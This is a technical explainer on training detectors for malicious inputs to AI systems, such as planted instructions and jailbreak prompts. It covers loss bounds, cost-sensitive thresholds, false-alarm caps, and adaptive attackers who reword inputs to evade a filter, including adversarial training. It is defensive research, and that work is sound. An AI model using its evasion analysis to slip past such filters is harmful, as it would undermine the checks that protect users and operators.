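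A loss with a square-root bound need not give a worse detector, because the excess surrogate risk may fall faster if the loss is curved. The simplest finite-sample argument guarantees only that a detector's surrogate risk approaches the best in its class at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. For strictly convex losses and suitable classes, Bartlett and colleagues prove rates close to 1/n. In their simulations with a ten-dimensional linear class and losses of differing convexity, the excess fell at about that rate once n was large for two of the three losses whose results they plot. The square root of 1/n is 1/√n, so a curved loss with a square-root bound can match a hinge loss whose excess risk falls as 1/√n.

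### Massart's noise condition

If nearly balanced inputs cause the square root, excluding them should remove it. Massart's noise condition does this by requiring eta(x) to be at least some fixed distance α from 1/2 at essentially every input. Every wrong decision then costs at least 2α in errors, and the flat part of Ψ near 0 no longer matters. Ψ(θ)/θ never decreases as θ grows, as Bartlett and colleagues show, so at each wrong decision the surrogate cost is at least Ψ(2α)/(2α) times the cost in errors. Averaging over inputs gives

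excess error ≤ [2α/Ψ(2α)] × excess surrogate risk.

Frank states a similar linear bound with the looser factor 1/Ψ(2α). For cross-entropy with α = 0.2, so that eta is never between 0.3 and 0.7, Frank's factor is 12.2 and the tighter one is 4.9. When α = 1/2, every input's label is certain, and both factors become 1/ln 2, the same factor as in the bound on misses at a threshold of 0.5.

The table compares the largest excess error that each bound allows.

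| Excess surrogate risk | Hinge | Cross-entropy, any eta | Cross-entropy, eta never between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 31.6% | 24.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 3.2% | 0.24% |
| 0.00005 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 0.024% |

The condition makes little difference at the top of the table but a large difference at the bottom. It is hard to check because nobody observes eta. For a text filter, it would fail if any sizeable group of sentences were about as likely to be planted as genuine, such as requests to forward an invoice when the filter's summary of the context does not show who wrote them.

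Bartlett and colleagues also analyse the milder assumption that inputs with eta near 1/2 are rare. If the share of inputs with eta within a distance d of 1/2 is at most proportional to d (leaving out those at exactly 1/2), the excess error under cross-entropy is at most proportional to the excess log loss to the power 2/3. Reducing the excess log loss by a factor of 1,000 then reduces the bound by a factor of 100, compared with about 32 with no assumption and 1,000 under Massart's condition. Whoever trains the detector does not need to know which assumption holds, because the training procedure is the same.

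### When the detector comes from a limited class

So far, f could be any function. If f is restricted to a particular class, minimising a consistent loss can produce a poor detector even when there is no noise and the whole population is available.

Suppose inputs are single numbers and the detector must have the form f(x) = wx + b. Of the inputs, 45% are malicious with x = 1, 45% are benign with x = -1, and 10% are malicious with x = -10. Every label is certain, so Massart's condition holds with α = 1/2. The detector f(x) = x has an error rate of 10%, since it is wrong only on the last group, and no other choice of w and b does better. Cross-entropy is lowest at w = 0 and b = 0.2, where p(x) = 0.55 for every input. This detector flags everything, so it is wrong on the 45% of inputs that are benign. Its loss is 0.688, compared with 1.28 for f(x) = x, which gives each input in the distant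 group a margin of -10 and a loss of 10. Unlike a straight line, a more flexible f could give that group a high score without affecting the others.

Some failure of this kind was to be expected, because if minimising a convex loss always came close to the best linear detector, it would quickly solve the problem that Feldman and colleagues proved NP-hard. Convex training avoids that difficulty by minimising a different objective, whose minimiser matches the best detector only if the class of detectors is rich enough.

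In a restricted class, an inconsistent loss can even be the better choice. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, describes experiments by Long and Servedio in which some losses that fail the general test, but are consistent within the class in use, performed significantly better than a loss that passes it. This led researchers to define consistency relative to a class H of detectors, and then to look for bounds that hold before the limit. Such an H-consistency bound has the form

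(error - lowest error in H) + M_01 ≤ Γ(surrogate risk - lowest surrogate risk in H + M_φ).

If the loss is convex and consistent, and the class can give any single input any score, then Γ is the inverse of Ψ, so the rates above still apply. The new terms M_01 and M_φ are the minimizability gaps for the 0-1 loss and the surrogate. Each gap is the lowest average loss of a single detector in H, minus the lowest average loss possible if we could pick a different detector from H for each input.

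For any single input in the example, some line makes the loss as close to zero as we like, so the second quantity is zero for both losses. Each gap therefore equals the lowest loss in the class, which is 0.688 for cross-entropy and 0.10 for the 0-1 loss. For the line that minimises cross-entropy, the bound allows an error up to 90 percentage points above that of the best line. The actual difference is 35 points, so the bound is correct but almost uninformative. Mao and colleagues stress that the gaps remain even when training minimises the surrogate perfectly, and they show that under general assumptions any bound of this type must include them.

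The gaps vanish if H contains every function, or if some detector in H fits all the data with a loss of essentially zero. Mao and colleagues consider the second case especially relevant to complex neural networks. A defender cannot compute a gap exactly, because it depends on eta, but the surrogate's gap is never larger than the expected loss of any detector in H. If a network in H has an expected cross-entropy of 0.01, the surrogate's gap is at most 0.01. The simple upper bound also limits that network's error rate to 0.01/ln 2, or 1.4%, without any theory of consistency.

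## How should the loss reflect that a miss costs more than a false alarm?

So far, misses and false alarms have counted equally, in the 0-1 loss and in the surrogates. Suppose instead that a miss costs a and a false alarm costs b. Flagging an input has an expected cost of (1-eta) b, and letting it through has an expected cost of eta a. The rule in Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Here that means flagging when eta a is larger than (1-eta) b, which rearranges to

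flag when eta(x) > b/(a+b).

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the detector should flag any input with more than a 50% chance of being malicious. If a miss costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%. Flagging inputs with exactly a 1% chance produces 99 false alarms for each attack caught, so the costs balance.

### Reweighting the loss or moving the threshold

Engineers can build the costs into training by multiplying the two halves of cross-entropy by them. A malicious input then contributes -a ln p(x) and a benign one -b ln(1-p(x)), so the conditional risk is

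C = -eta a ln p - (1-eta) b ln(1-p).

Setting its slope to zero gives

p = a eta / (a eta + b (1-eta)).

The p that minimises the weighted loss is above 1/2 exactly when a eta is larger than b (1-eta), so a detector that flags at the usual threshold of 0.5 follows the cost rule. However, p no longer estimates eta. With costs of 99 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, an input with eta = 0.05 gets p = 0.84. The weights add ln(a/b), or 4.6 in this example, to the score at every input.

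The alternative is to train with plain cross-entropy, whose minimiser is p = eta, and flag an input when p exceeds b/(a+b). According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, the default threshold of 0.5 is most likely not optimal when errors have different costs. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 also tightens the earlier bound on misses, from 7.2% to 1.1% when the average cross-entropy on malicious inputs is 0.05.

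Both methods give the same decisions if f can be any function and training finds the minimum. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) shows when their decisions can differ. If the class of detectors contains the true probabilities, then with enough data the moved threshold is optimal for every cost ratio, and the detector doesn't need retraining when the costs change. If the class does not contain them, the best detector in it can depend on the costs in ways that moving a threshold cannot reproduce. In the paper's example, there are two features, one class is more spread out along the first and the other class along the second, and the detector must be a straight line. Moving the threshold shifts the line without rotating it, but the lowest-cost line rotates as the cost ratio changes, and the best lines at the two extremes are at right angles.

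The gap was often modest in their experiments, all of which used linear detectors. On two data sets with 306 and 748 examples, the cost-sensitive methods had no substantial advantage over a moved threshold. In a test on 1,000 bank loans, where the costs differed from loan to loan, weighting earned an average of 19.8 Deutschmarks per applicant (standard error 14.7) and the moved threshold earned 3.0 (standard error 18.1). The averages alone are weak evidence that weighting is better, although a sign test favoured it (p < 0.01).

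Dmochowski and colleagues warn that weighting makes a detector more likely to overfit when the heavily weighted examples are few. If 50 malicious examples carry most of the total weight, the detector in effect learns from little more than 50 examples. Weights also matter less for a network that can fit every training example, because the same parameters then bring both the weighted and unweighted losses close to zero.

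Moving the threshold has a different weakness because it requires p to be accurate near the new threshold. The 54 jailbreak prompts that ProtectAI-v2 missed in Biswas's tests had an average p of about 0.005. At least half of them must have had p below 0.01, so a threshold of 0.01, set for costs of 99 to 1, would still have missed those.

Engineers often give the rarer class more weight because it is rare, which implicitly sets the costs. If a share π of the training data is malicious and the weights make the two classes count equally, then a/b = (1-π)/π and the implied threshold is eta = π. With 1% malicious examples, this gives the same rule as making a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) repeats Steinwart's warning that weights which work well on unbalanced data need not match the real costs.

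### Guarantees for weighted losses

Scott extends the theory of Bartlett and colleagues to unequal costs. For convex losses that are differentiable at a score of 0, the resulting test requires the malicious half of the loss to slope down at 0, the benign half to slope up, and their expected slopes to cancel when eta equals b/(a+b). Weighted cross-entropy passes because its slopes at 0 are -a/2 and b/2.

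Some plausible modifications to the loss fail. Suppose an engineer accepts a smaller margin on benign inputs and doubles their scores inside a hinge loss, so that it reaches zero at a score of -1/2 instead of -1. The benign slope doubles, the slopes now cancel at eta = 2/3, and minimising the loss no longer gives the best detector for equal costs. Scott shows that halving the weight on the benign part of the loss fixes this.

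A loss that passes the test comes with a bound on the excess cost, which is the detector's average cost minus the lowest possible. For the weighted hinge loss, the excess cost is at most the excess surrogate risk, as it was for equal costs. For weighted cross-entropy, Scott's formula relates the bound to the function Ψ from the equal-cost case. A wrong decision at an input raises the expected cost by d = |a eta - b(1-eta)| and the expected surrogate loss by at least

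w Ψ(d/w), where w = a eta + b(1-eta).

Jensen's inequality again extends this to the average. With costs of 99 and 1, an excess surrogate risk of 0.005 allows an excess cost of up to about 0.15 per input under weighted cross-entropy, compared with 0.005 under the weighted hinge. A detector that gives every input a score of 0 reaches the cross-entropy limit if eta is 0.0115 everywhere. If only one input in 10,000 is malicious, flagging nothing has an average cost of 0.0099 per input, so the excess surrogate risk must be far smaller than 0.005 for the cross-entropy bound to be useful.

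Costs also vary within a class, since an instruction to empty a bank account does more harm than one to reply in French. Scott (2011), in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*, multiplies each example's loss by its own cost and proves similar bounds. The hinge bound is still linear. For logistic loss with bounded costs, the excess cost is at most proportional to the square root of the excess surrogate risk when that risk is small.

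### When attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious inputs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of benign ones. Out of a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only about 9% of its flags are correct (95 of roughly 1,095).

Catching more attacks would hardly help, because with perfect detection the figure is still 9.1%. The false-alarm rate makes the difference:

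| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90.5% |

Whether 9% precision is acceptable depends on the costs. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the detector's 5 misses and 1,000 false alarms cost 1,495 in total, while flagging nothing costs 9,900. The detector is well worth running, even though 91% of its flags are wrong. An operator who would switch it off either does not believe the 99 to 1 ratio or lacks the capacity to handle 1,000 false alarms.

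The rarity of malicious inputs also changes the threshold if the training data has a different mix from deployment. Dmochowski and colleagues point out that only the product of cost and frequency matters. Suppose engineers train a detector with plain cross-entropy on equal numbers of malicious and benign inputs, but benign inputs outnumber malicious ones by 9,999 to 1 in deployment. If the detector outputs p, the odds in deployment that the input is malicious are p/(1-p) divided by 9,999. A miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, so the detector should flag an input when those odds are above 1/99, which means p/(1-p) must be above 101 and p above about 0.99. The threshold is this high despite the cost of a miss because the ratio of benign to malicious inputs is 101 times the cost ratio.

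### A cap on false alarms

Often nobody can name the costs. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, give the example of medicine, where putting a price on telling a cancer patient that they are healthy is ethically impossible. A limit on false alarms is easier to state, because it follows from how many flags people can review or how many interruptions users will tolerate. Neyman-Pearson classification, named after two founders of statistical testing, starts from that limit:

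minimise the miss rate, subject to a false-alarm rate of at most α.

A second advantage, according to Scott (2005) in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification*, is that the Neyman-Pearson problem does not depend on how common attacks are, because the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are each averages within a single class. This matters when the mix of classes differs between training and deployment.

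The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best detector if the two distributions are known. That detector flags x when the likelihood ratio, the probability density of x among malicious inputs divided by its density among benign ones, is above a threshold set to use the full allowance α. The cost rule also flags x when the likelihood ratio is above a threshold, because eta rises with that ratio. Every value of α therefore corresponds to some cost ratio, as long as the distributions are known and smooth enough.

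Finding that ratio from a finite sample is unreliable. Li and colleagues simulated the obvious method of trying a range of costs and keeping a detector whose error rate on held-out data is just under the cap. They set the cap at 10% and tested each combination of four learning methods and three kinds of data 200 times, with 1,000 training examples. In nine of the twelve combinations, the true error rate exceeded the cap in 19.5% to 82.5% of the repeats. Choosing a detector that only just passes tends to select one whose held-out error rate is below its true error rate by chance.

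A 2018 theorem by Tong and others gives a safer way to set the threshold. The defender trains the score on one part of the data, applies it to m benign inputs not used in training, and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false-alarm rate can exceed the cap α only if none of the m inputs fell in the highest-scoring share α of the benign population, which has probability (1-α)^m. For a cap of 0.1% and 95% confidence, m must be at least 2,995. With 10,000 held-out inputs the threshold can be lower, but it may allow at most four false alarms among them, rather than the ten expected at a rate of 0.1%. The guarantee does not limit misses, but it still holds when an attacker changes only malicious inputs, because it depends only on benign ones.

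Comparing two detectors under a cap on the false-alarm rate is also awkward, because nobody knows the rate exactly and a slight excess may be harmless. Scott (2005) proposes a score equal to the miss rate plus any excess over the cap, as a fraction of the cap. Under a cap of 0.1%, a detector that misses 5% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.11% scores 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. If its false-alarm rate is 0.2%, it scores 1.05, which is worse than the score of 1 for flagging nothing.

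### Putting a surrogate in the constraint

The capped problem contains the 0-1 loss twice, in the objective and in the constraint. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification, Convexity and Stochastic Constraints*, replace both with a convex surrogate φ that is never below the 0-1 loss. Their detectors are weighted averages of M simple classifiers, each with scores between -1 and 1. The problem becomes

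minimise the average φ over malicious inputs, subject to an average φ over benign inputs of at most α,

which is convex in the weights, so standard algorithms can solve it.

The new constraint is conservative. Since φ is at least 1 on every false alarm and never negative, keeping its average at or below α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. But a detector can meet the false-alarm limit and still violate the constraint. If every benign input has a score of -3, there are no false alarms, but the average logistic loss (divided by ln 2) is 0.07, which exceeds a cap of 1%. If scores are limited to between -1 and 1, this loss is at least 0.45 on every benign input, so no detector can satisfy a cap below 0.45. The hinge loss avoids this problem because it reaches 0 at a score of -1.

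Rigollet and Tong also tighten the cap to α - κ/√n so that it holds for the whole population with high probability. Here n is the number of benign examples, and κ depends on the surrogate, on M and on the required confidence. For the hinge loss, 100 simple classifiers and 95% confidence, κ is 16.3, so the tightened cap is above zero only if n is at least 26,500 for α = 10%, or 265 million for α = 0.1%. The held-out threshold needs only 2,995 benign inputs for α = 0.1%, because its guarantee has to hold for one fixed score function instead of every weighted average of the classifiers at once.

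Being cautious about false alarms can increase misses. Rigollet and Tong prove that, with enough data, the surrogate miss rate approaches the lowest that the surrogate constraint allows, and the gap shrinks with the inverse square root of each class's sample size. But the true miss rate may never approach the lowest that the original cap on false alarms allows. In their example, malicious and benign inputs have the same distribution, and combining the two available classifiers yields a detector that flags either a share α of all inputs or nothing. Tightening the cap at all rules out the first option and raises the miss rate from 1-α to 1. This increase is only α, but it does not shrink as the data grows.

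### Losses aimed at the highest benign scores

When the false-alarm rate is capped at 0.1%, only the highest-scoring benign inputs affect the threshold. With n benign examples and a cap of τ, the best threshold for any score function is the k-th highest benign score, where k = ⌊τn⌋ + 1. With 10,000 benign examples and a cap of 0.1%, k = 11, so the miss rate is the share of malicious inputs that score no higher than the 11th-highest benign input.

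Cross-entropy averages the loss over all inputs. Suppose detectors C and D both give every malicious input a score of 3. Of 10,000 benign inputs, C gives 9,980 a score of -6 and the other 20 a score of 4, while D gives all of them a score of -2.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy on benign inputs | 0.011 | 0.127 |
| Chance that a random malicious input outscores a random benign one (AUC) | 99.8% | 100% |
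| Attacks caught with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| τ-FPL loss at a cap of 0.1% | 4 | 0 |

C has the lower cross-entropy, and reweighting the classes doesn't change that, because the two detectors give malicious inputs the same scores. But the threshold must be at least 4 to allow only ten false alarms, and at any such threshold C misses every attack.

The last row uses a loss from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *τ-FPL*. Comparing malicious inputs with the k-th highest benign score is exact, but they prove that optimising it is NP-hard for linear detectors, even after replacing the 0-1 loss with a surrogate. They therefore compare each malicious input with the average of the k highest benign scores:

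average over malicious x of max(0, 1-u)², where u = f(x) - (average of the k highest benign scores).

That average is never below the k-th highest score, so the loss is still an upper bound on the miss rate at the cap. It is also convex in the weights of a linear detector. Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this form is never larger than the surrogate-constrained objective built from the same surrogate, and so approximates the capped problem at least as closely. Each step of their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of examples. A separate step sets the final threshold.

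A fixed cost weight is a poor substitute for a cap. For any fixed weight, minimising the weighted error minimises only a lower bound on the capped problem, so a low weighted error does not show that the detector respects the cap. Finding the right weight requires solving the capped problem first.

τ-FPL belongs to a family of methods that optimise the partial AUC. The full AUC averages the detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and the partial AUC covers only the range that matters. *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (2025) applies the idea in the opposite direction, by requiring the detector to catch every anomaly in training and then minimising false alarms. Its loss compares the anomalies with the normal examples that are hardest to separate from them, using a squared hinge. Here a single low-scoring anomaly determines the threshold.

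To detect small targets in infrared images, *Boosting Infrared Small Target Detection via Logit-Domain Contrast and Adaptive Shape Refinement* (2026) adds a penalty to the usual loss for background pixels whose predicted target probability is above a set threshold, with larger weights for higher probabilities. This focuses training on the worst false alarms, but the threshold is a probability rather than a share of the benign inputs, so it does not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

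Other recent detectors are trained in the ordinary way and apply the false-alarm cap only in testing. *Dolphin broadband transient vocalization detection in impulsive ambient noise* (2026) trains with plain cross-entropy and reports the detection rate at 1% false alarms, because even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false detections in long recordings. *WaveDetect* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, uses a cap of 0.1% and warns that the AUC can hide weak performance at low false-alarm rates, as it does for detector C.

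Two papers extend the capped problem. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) lets the classifier withhold a decision, to try to control both kinds of error among the inputs it does decide. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) covers the case where benign and malicious inputs both differ between the training data and deployment. Where possible, its method picks a detector with a nearly minimal surrogate miss rate on both distributions. The limit it proves on excess misses depends on how closely performance on one distribution carries over to the other. In this setting, the deployment distribution does not depend on which detector the method picks.

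## What changes when the attacker responds to the detector?

The guarantees so far relate a detector's loss to its errors on one fixed distribution of inputs. If attackers adapt, the distribution of malicious inputs depends on the detector. If w is the list of all the detector's weights, D(w) is the distribution of malicious inputs that arrive once that detector is in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict, calls D the distribution map. In ordinary drift, by contrast, the data changes for reasons unrelated to the detector. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that methods built for drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

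Let L(w, v) be the average cross-entropy of detector w on malicious inputs from D(v). The earlier limit on misses still holds for the inputs that arrive after deployment:

expected miss rate on D(w) ≤ 1-exp(-L(w, w)).

But engineers who train on attacks collected while an older detector v was in use can measure only L(w, v), which does not limit the misses on D(w). Suppose w gives every collected attack p = 0.95, so L(w, v) is 0.051. Attackers then reword their inputs, which lowers every score by 4. The new p is 0.26, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses every attack. L(w, w) is now 1.35, which limits the expected miss rate to at most 74%, and the actual expected rate is also 74%.

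The old loss, L(w, v), is still useful if something limits how far attackers can lower the score. Lowering a score by one unit never raises -ln p by more than one. If attackers start from the collected inputs and can lower each score by at most B, then the new loss, L(w, w), is at most L(w, v) + B. With an old loss of 0.05 and B = 0.1, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses at most 21.6% of the new inputs. With B = 4, the bound on missed inputs is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

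Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. The filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, and it missed 94 of the spam emails. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter inserted up to 20 words into each spam email, the same filter missed all 481.

### The weakest input and repeated attempts

Detector A from the earlier example gives 99 of 100 malicious inputs p = 0.999 and the last one p = 0.000001, while detector B gives all 100 p = 0.95. If each detector flags an input with probability p and an attacker picks one of the 100 inputs uniformly at random, the attacker gets past A 1.1% of the time and past B 5% of the time. An attacker who has found A's weak input sends only that one, and A catches it once in a million attempts. B has no weaker input to find, so the attacker still gets past it 5% of the time.

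If A's weak input had p = 0.01, A would have a lower average cross-entropy than B (0.047 compared with 0.051), although the attacker would get past A 99% of the time. One input can account for all of the loss, so an average of L over n inputs guarantees only that p is at least exp(-nL) on the worst one. For B this bound is 0.006, far below the true value of 0.95. With L = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 10^-217. It also covers only the inputs in the average, and an attacker can write a new one.

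Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance q of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts does is

1-(1-q)^k.

| Miss rate per attempt | 6 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A detector that misses 1% of attacks lets at least one through in 63% of campaigns of 100 attempts. Reducing that 63% to 1% requires a miss rate of about 0.01%. An operator can also leave the miss rate at 1% and block an account after three flagged inputs, which lowers the attacker's chance of success with that account to 3%.

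If a detector flags each attempt independently at random, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1-exp(-kL), where L is the average cross-entropy over those attempts. A threshold detector always returns the same result for the same input, so resending a flagged input doesn't help. The formula still applies if the attacker draws a new wording at random each time and 1% of wordings get through. Real attackers may do better than this, since they can learn from each failure and reuse a wording that works.

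### Between the average and the worst case

A defender who worries about weak inputs could minimise the largest loss in the training set instead of the average. Tilted losses lie in between. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) defines them, with a tilt that is here called γ, as

(1/γ) ln(average of exp(γ × loss)).

The tilted loss approaches the average loss as γ goes to 0 and the largest loss as γ goes to infinity. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes that it never decreases as γ grows. When the loss is -ln p, exp(γ × loss) is p^(-γ), so with γ = 1 the tilted loss is the logarithm of the average of 1/p.

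Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is another compromise. It averages only the worst losses, such as the worst 10%. The loss in τ-FPL uses the same idea for false alarms by focusing on the highest benign scores. The table shows these objectives applied to detector B and to the version of A whose weak input has p = 0.01.

| Objective | A, weak input at p = 0.01 | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.047 | 0.051 |
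| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 0.461 | 0.051 |
| Tilted, γ = 1 | 0.689 | 0.051 |
| Tilted, γ = 5 | 3.684 | 0.051 |
| Largest | 4.605 | 0.051 |

A ranks first only under the average. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) describes the tilted loss as a worst-case reweighting of the data. An imagined opponent weights the inputs to maximize the weighted loss minus a penalty for departing from equal weights. The penalty is 1/γ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The opponent's best weights are proportional to p^(-γ). For A with γ = 1, the weak input gets 50% of the weight instead of 1%, which makes the slope of the objective with respect to that input's score about 50 times as steep. Conditional value at risk with a share of 10% has the same form, except that there is no penalty and no input can get more than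 ten times its equal share.

Both objectives stay convex in the weights if the detector is linear and the loss is convex. A practical drawback is that a benign email mislabelled as malicious would also have a high loss and so get a large weight. A negative γ has the opposite effect, and *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* studies that case. More importantly for detection, these objectives only reweight inputs already in the training set. To cover inputs an attacker might write, the maximum has to range over the attack set.

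### The gradient when the attacker reacts

Let x*(w) be the version of a malicious input x that the attacker sends against weights w, and let ℓ be the cross-entropy. The defender wants a low average of ℓ(w, x*(w)). Changing w changes this loss directly and also through the attacker's choice, so by the chain rule the gradient is

average of [ ∇_w ℓ + (dx*/dw)ᵀ ∇_x ℓ ],

with both slopes of ℓ taken at x*(w). The first term is the ordinary training gradient with the attack held fixed. The second is the effect of the attacker's reaction.

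A small example shows how much the second term can matter. Inputs are single numbers, the score is f(x) = wx, and all benign inputs lie at 0, where the score is 0 for every w. The attacker starts from x = 3, wants a low score, and incurs a penalty of (x-3)²/2 for moving. Minimising wx + (x-3)²/2 gives x* = 3-w. At w = 2 the attack is at 1 and its score is 2. Raising w to 2.1 would raise the score to 2.1 if the attack stayed at 1, but the attacker moves to 0.9 and the score falls to 1.89. A training gradient that ignores this reaction therefore has the wrong sign. A defender who followed it would keep raising w until w = 3, where the attack is at 0 and is indistinguishable from a benign input. The defender's best choice is w = 1.5, where the attack's score is 2.25.

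Computing the reaction term means differentiating through the attacker's optimisation. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) compares how the time and memory requirements of two gradient procedures grow.

Training can drop the term when the attacker maximises the defender's own loss ℓ over a fixed attack set. If the worst attack is in the interior of the set, the slope ∇_x ℓ is zero there, since otherwise a small move would raise the loss. If the worst attack is on the boundary, it can slide along the boundary as w changes, but this does not change the loss to first order. In the example, an attacker who could move at most 1 from x = 3 without penalty would choose x = 2 for every positive w, and raising w would always help the defender. The attacker who was penalised for moving was not maximising the defender's loss, so the argument did not apply.

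Danskin's theorem describes how the worst-case loss changes with w. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) state it for a compact attack set (for ordinary features, closed and bounded) and a loss ℓ with a continuous gradient in w. If a single attack attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals ∇_w ℓ at that attack. If several attacks tie, the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction is the largest of the slopes of ℓ at those attacks in that direction.

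Mądry and colleagues also derived the corollary that a small step against the gradient at any one worst attack lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which such a step can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. The corollary can fail when several attacks tie for worst. Suppose an attacker can disguise an input in two ways, with features (2, -1) and (-1, 2), and a linear detector has weights (0, 0). Both disguises score 0 and have a loss of 0.693. A step based on the first disguise moves the weights to, say, (0.2, -0.1). The first disguise's score rises to 0.5, but the second's falls to -0.4, so the worst-case loss rises to 0.913. A smaller step still raises the loss, but by less. Using the average of the two gradients instead moves the weights towards (0.1,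 0.1), where both scores are 0.1 and the worst-case loss is 0.644. Latorre and colleagues' method likewise looks for the best combination of the gradients from several attacks, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method for text classifiers.

The error does little harm in a convex problem. In the example, the second disguise is now the worst, so the next step moves the weights towards (-1, 2), and the two steps together go in roughly the right direction. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that training works for linear classifiers by combining a version of Danskin's theorem that allows ties with standard results on this kind of zigzag descent. No such proof exists for neural networks, but Latorre and colleagues concede that the usual method still gives better results on common network designs, and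 that current theory cannot explain why.

A more basic difficulty is that the attack used in training may be weak. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where an attack weaker than the worst one produces a zero gradient, so training stops. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because training never solves the attacker's problem exactly, though the resulting networks seem robust in practice.

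### Adversarial training step by step

Mądry and colleagues turned these ideas into the algorithm that most later work builds on. It repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled training inputs.
2. Start an attack on each input from a random point within epsilon of it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every feature by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If this leaves the attack set, return to the nearest point inside it. Do this several times.
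4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked inputs, holding those inputs fixed.
5. Update the weights.

Step 3 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. Training drops the reaction term in step 4. The simulated attacker here maximises the same cross-entropy that the defender minimises, a choice the next section examines.

Their main tests used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They compared training on attacks made with seven PGD steps of size 2 against ordinary training and training on a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size 8. The table gives the accuracy of their larger network.

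| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training against one simulated attacker may not protect against another. The network in the middle row, trained on FGSM, had learned to recognise the narrow set of inputs that this attack produces. It was more accurate on them than on unaltered photographs, but it misclassified every photograph altered by PGD. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give every input the same class.

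If training reaches a low worst-case loss, the earlier bound does apply to adaptive attackers. Let R be the largest cross-entropy within each attack set, averaged over malicious inputs. The share of malicious inputs for which any allowed attack gets past a threshold of 0.5 is at most R/ln 2. But PGD gives only a lower bound on R. In the bottom row, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when the attack took 20 steps instead of 7. On MNIST handwritten digits, it fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attack went from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs of 100 steps.

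Mądry and colleagues argue that the remaining gap is small for attackers who rely on gradients. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several inputs, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They accept that isolated worse attacks could exist, and a bound on R has to include these even if gradient methods cannot find them.

### Who moves first

Adversarial training assumes the attacker sees the finished detector before choosing an input. Game theory distinguishes this order of play from others, and the best detector depends on the order. The table uses the earlier example of an attacker who starts from x = 3 and is penalized for moving.

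| Order of play | w | Attack | Score of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector first, anticipating the reaction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Both at once | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain fully on the latest attack, with w between -5 and 5 | 5, -5, 5, ... | -2, 8, -2, ... | -10, -40, -10, ... |

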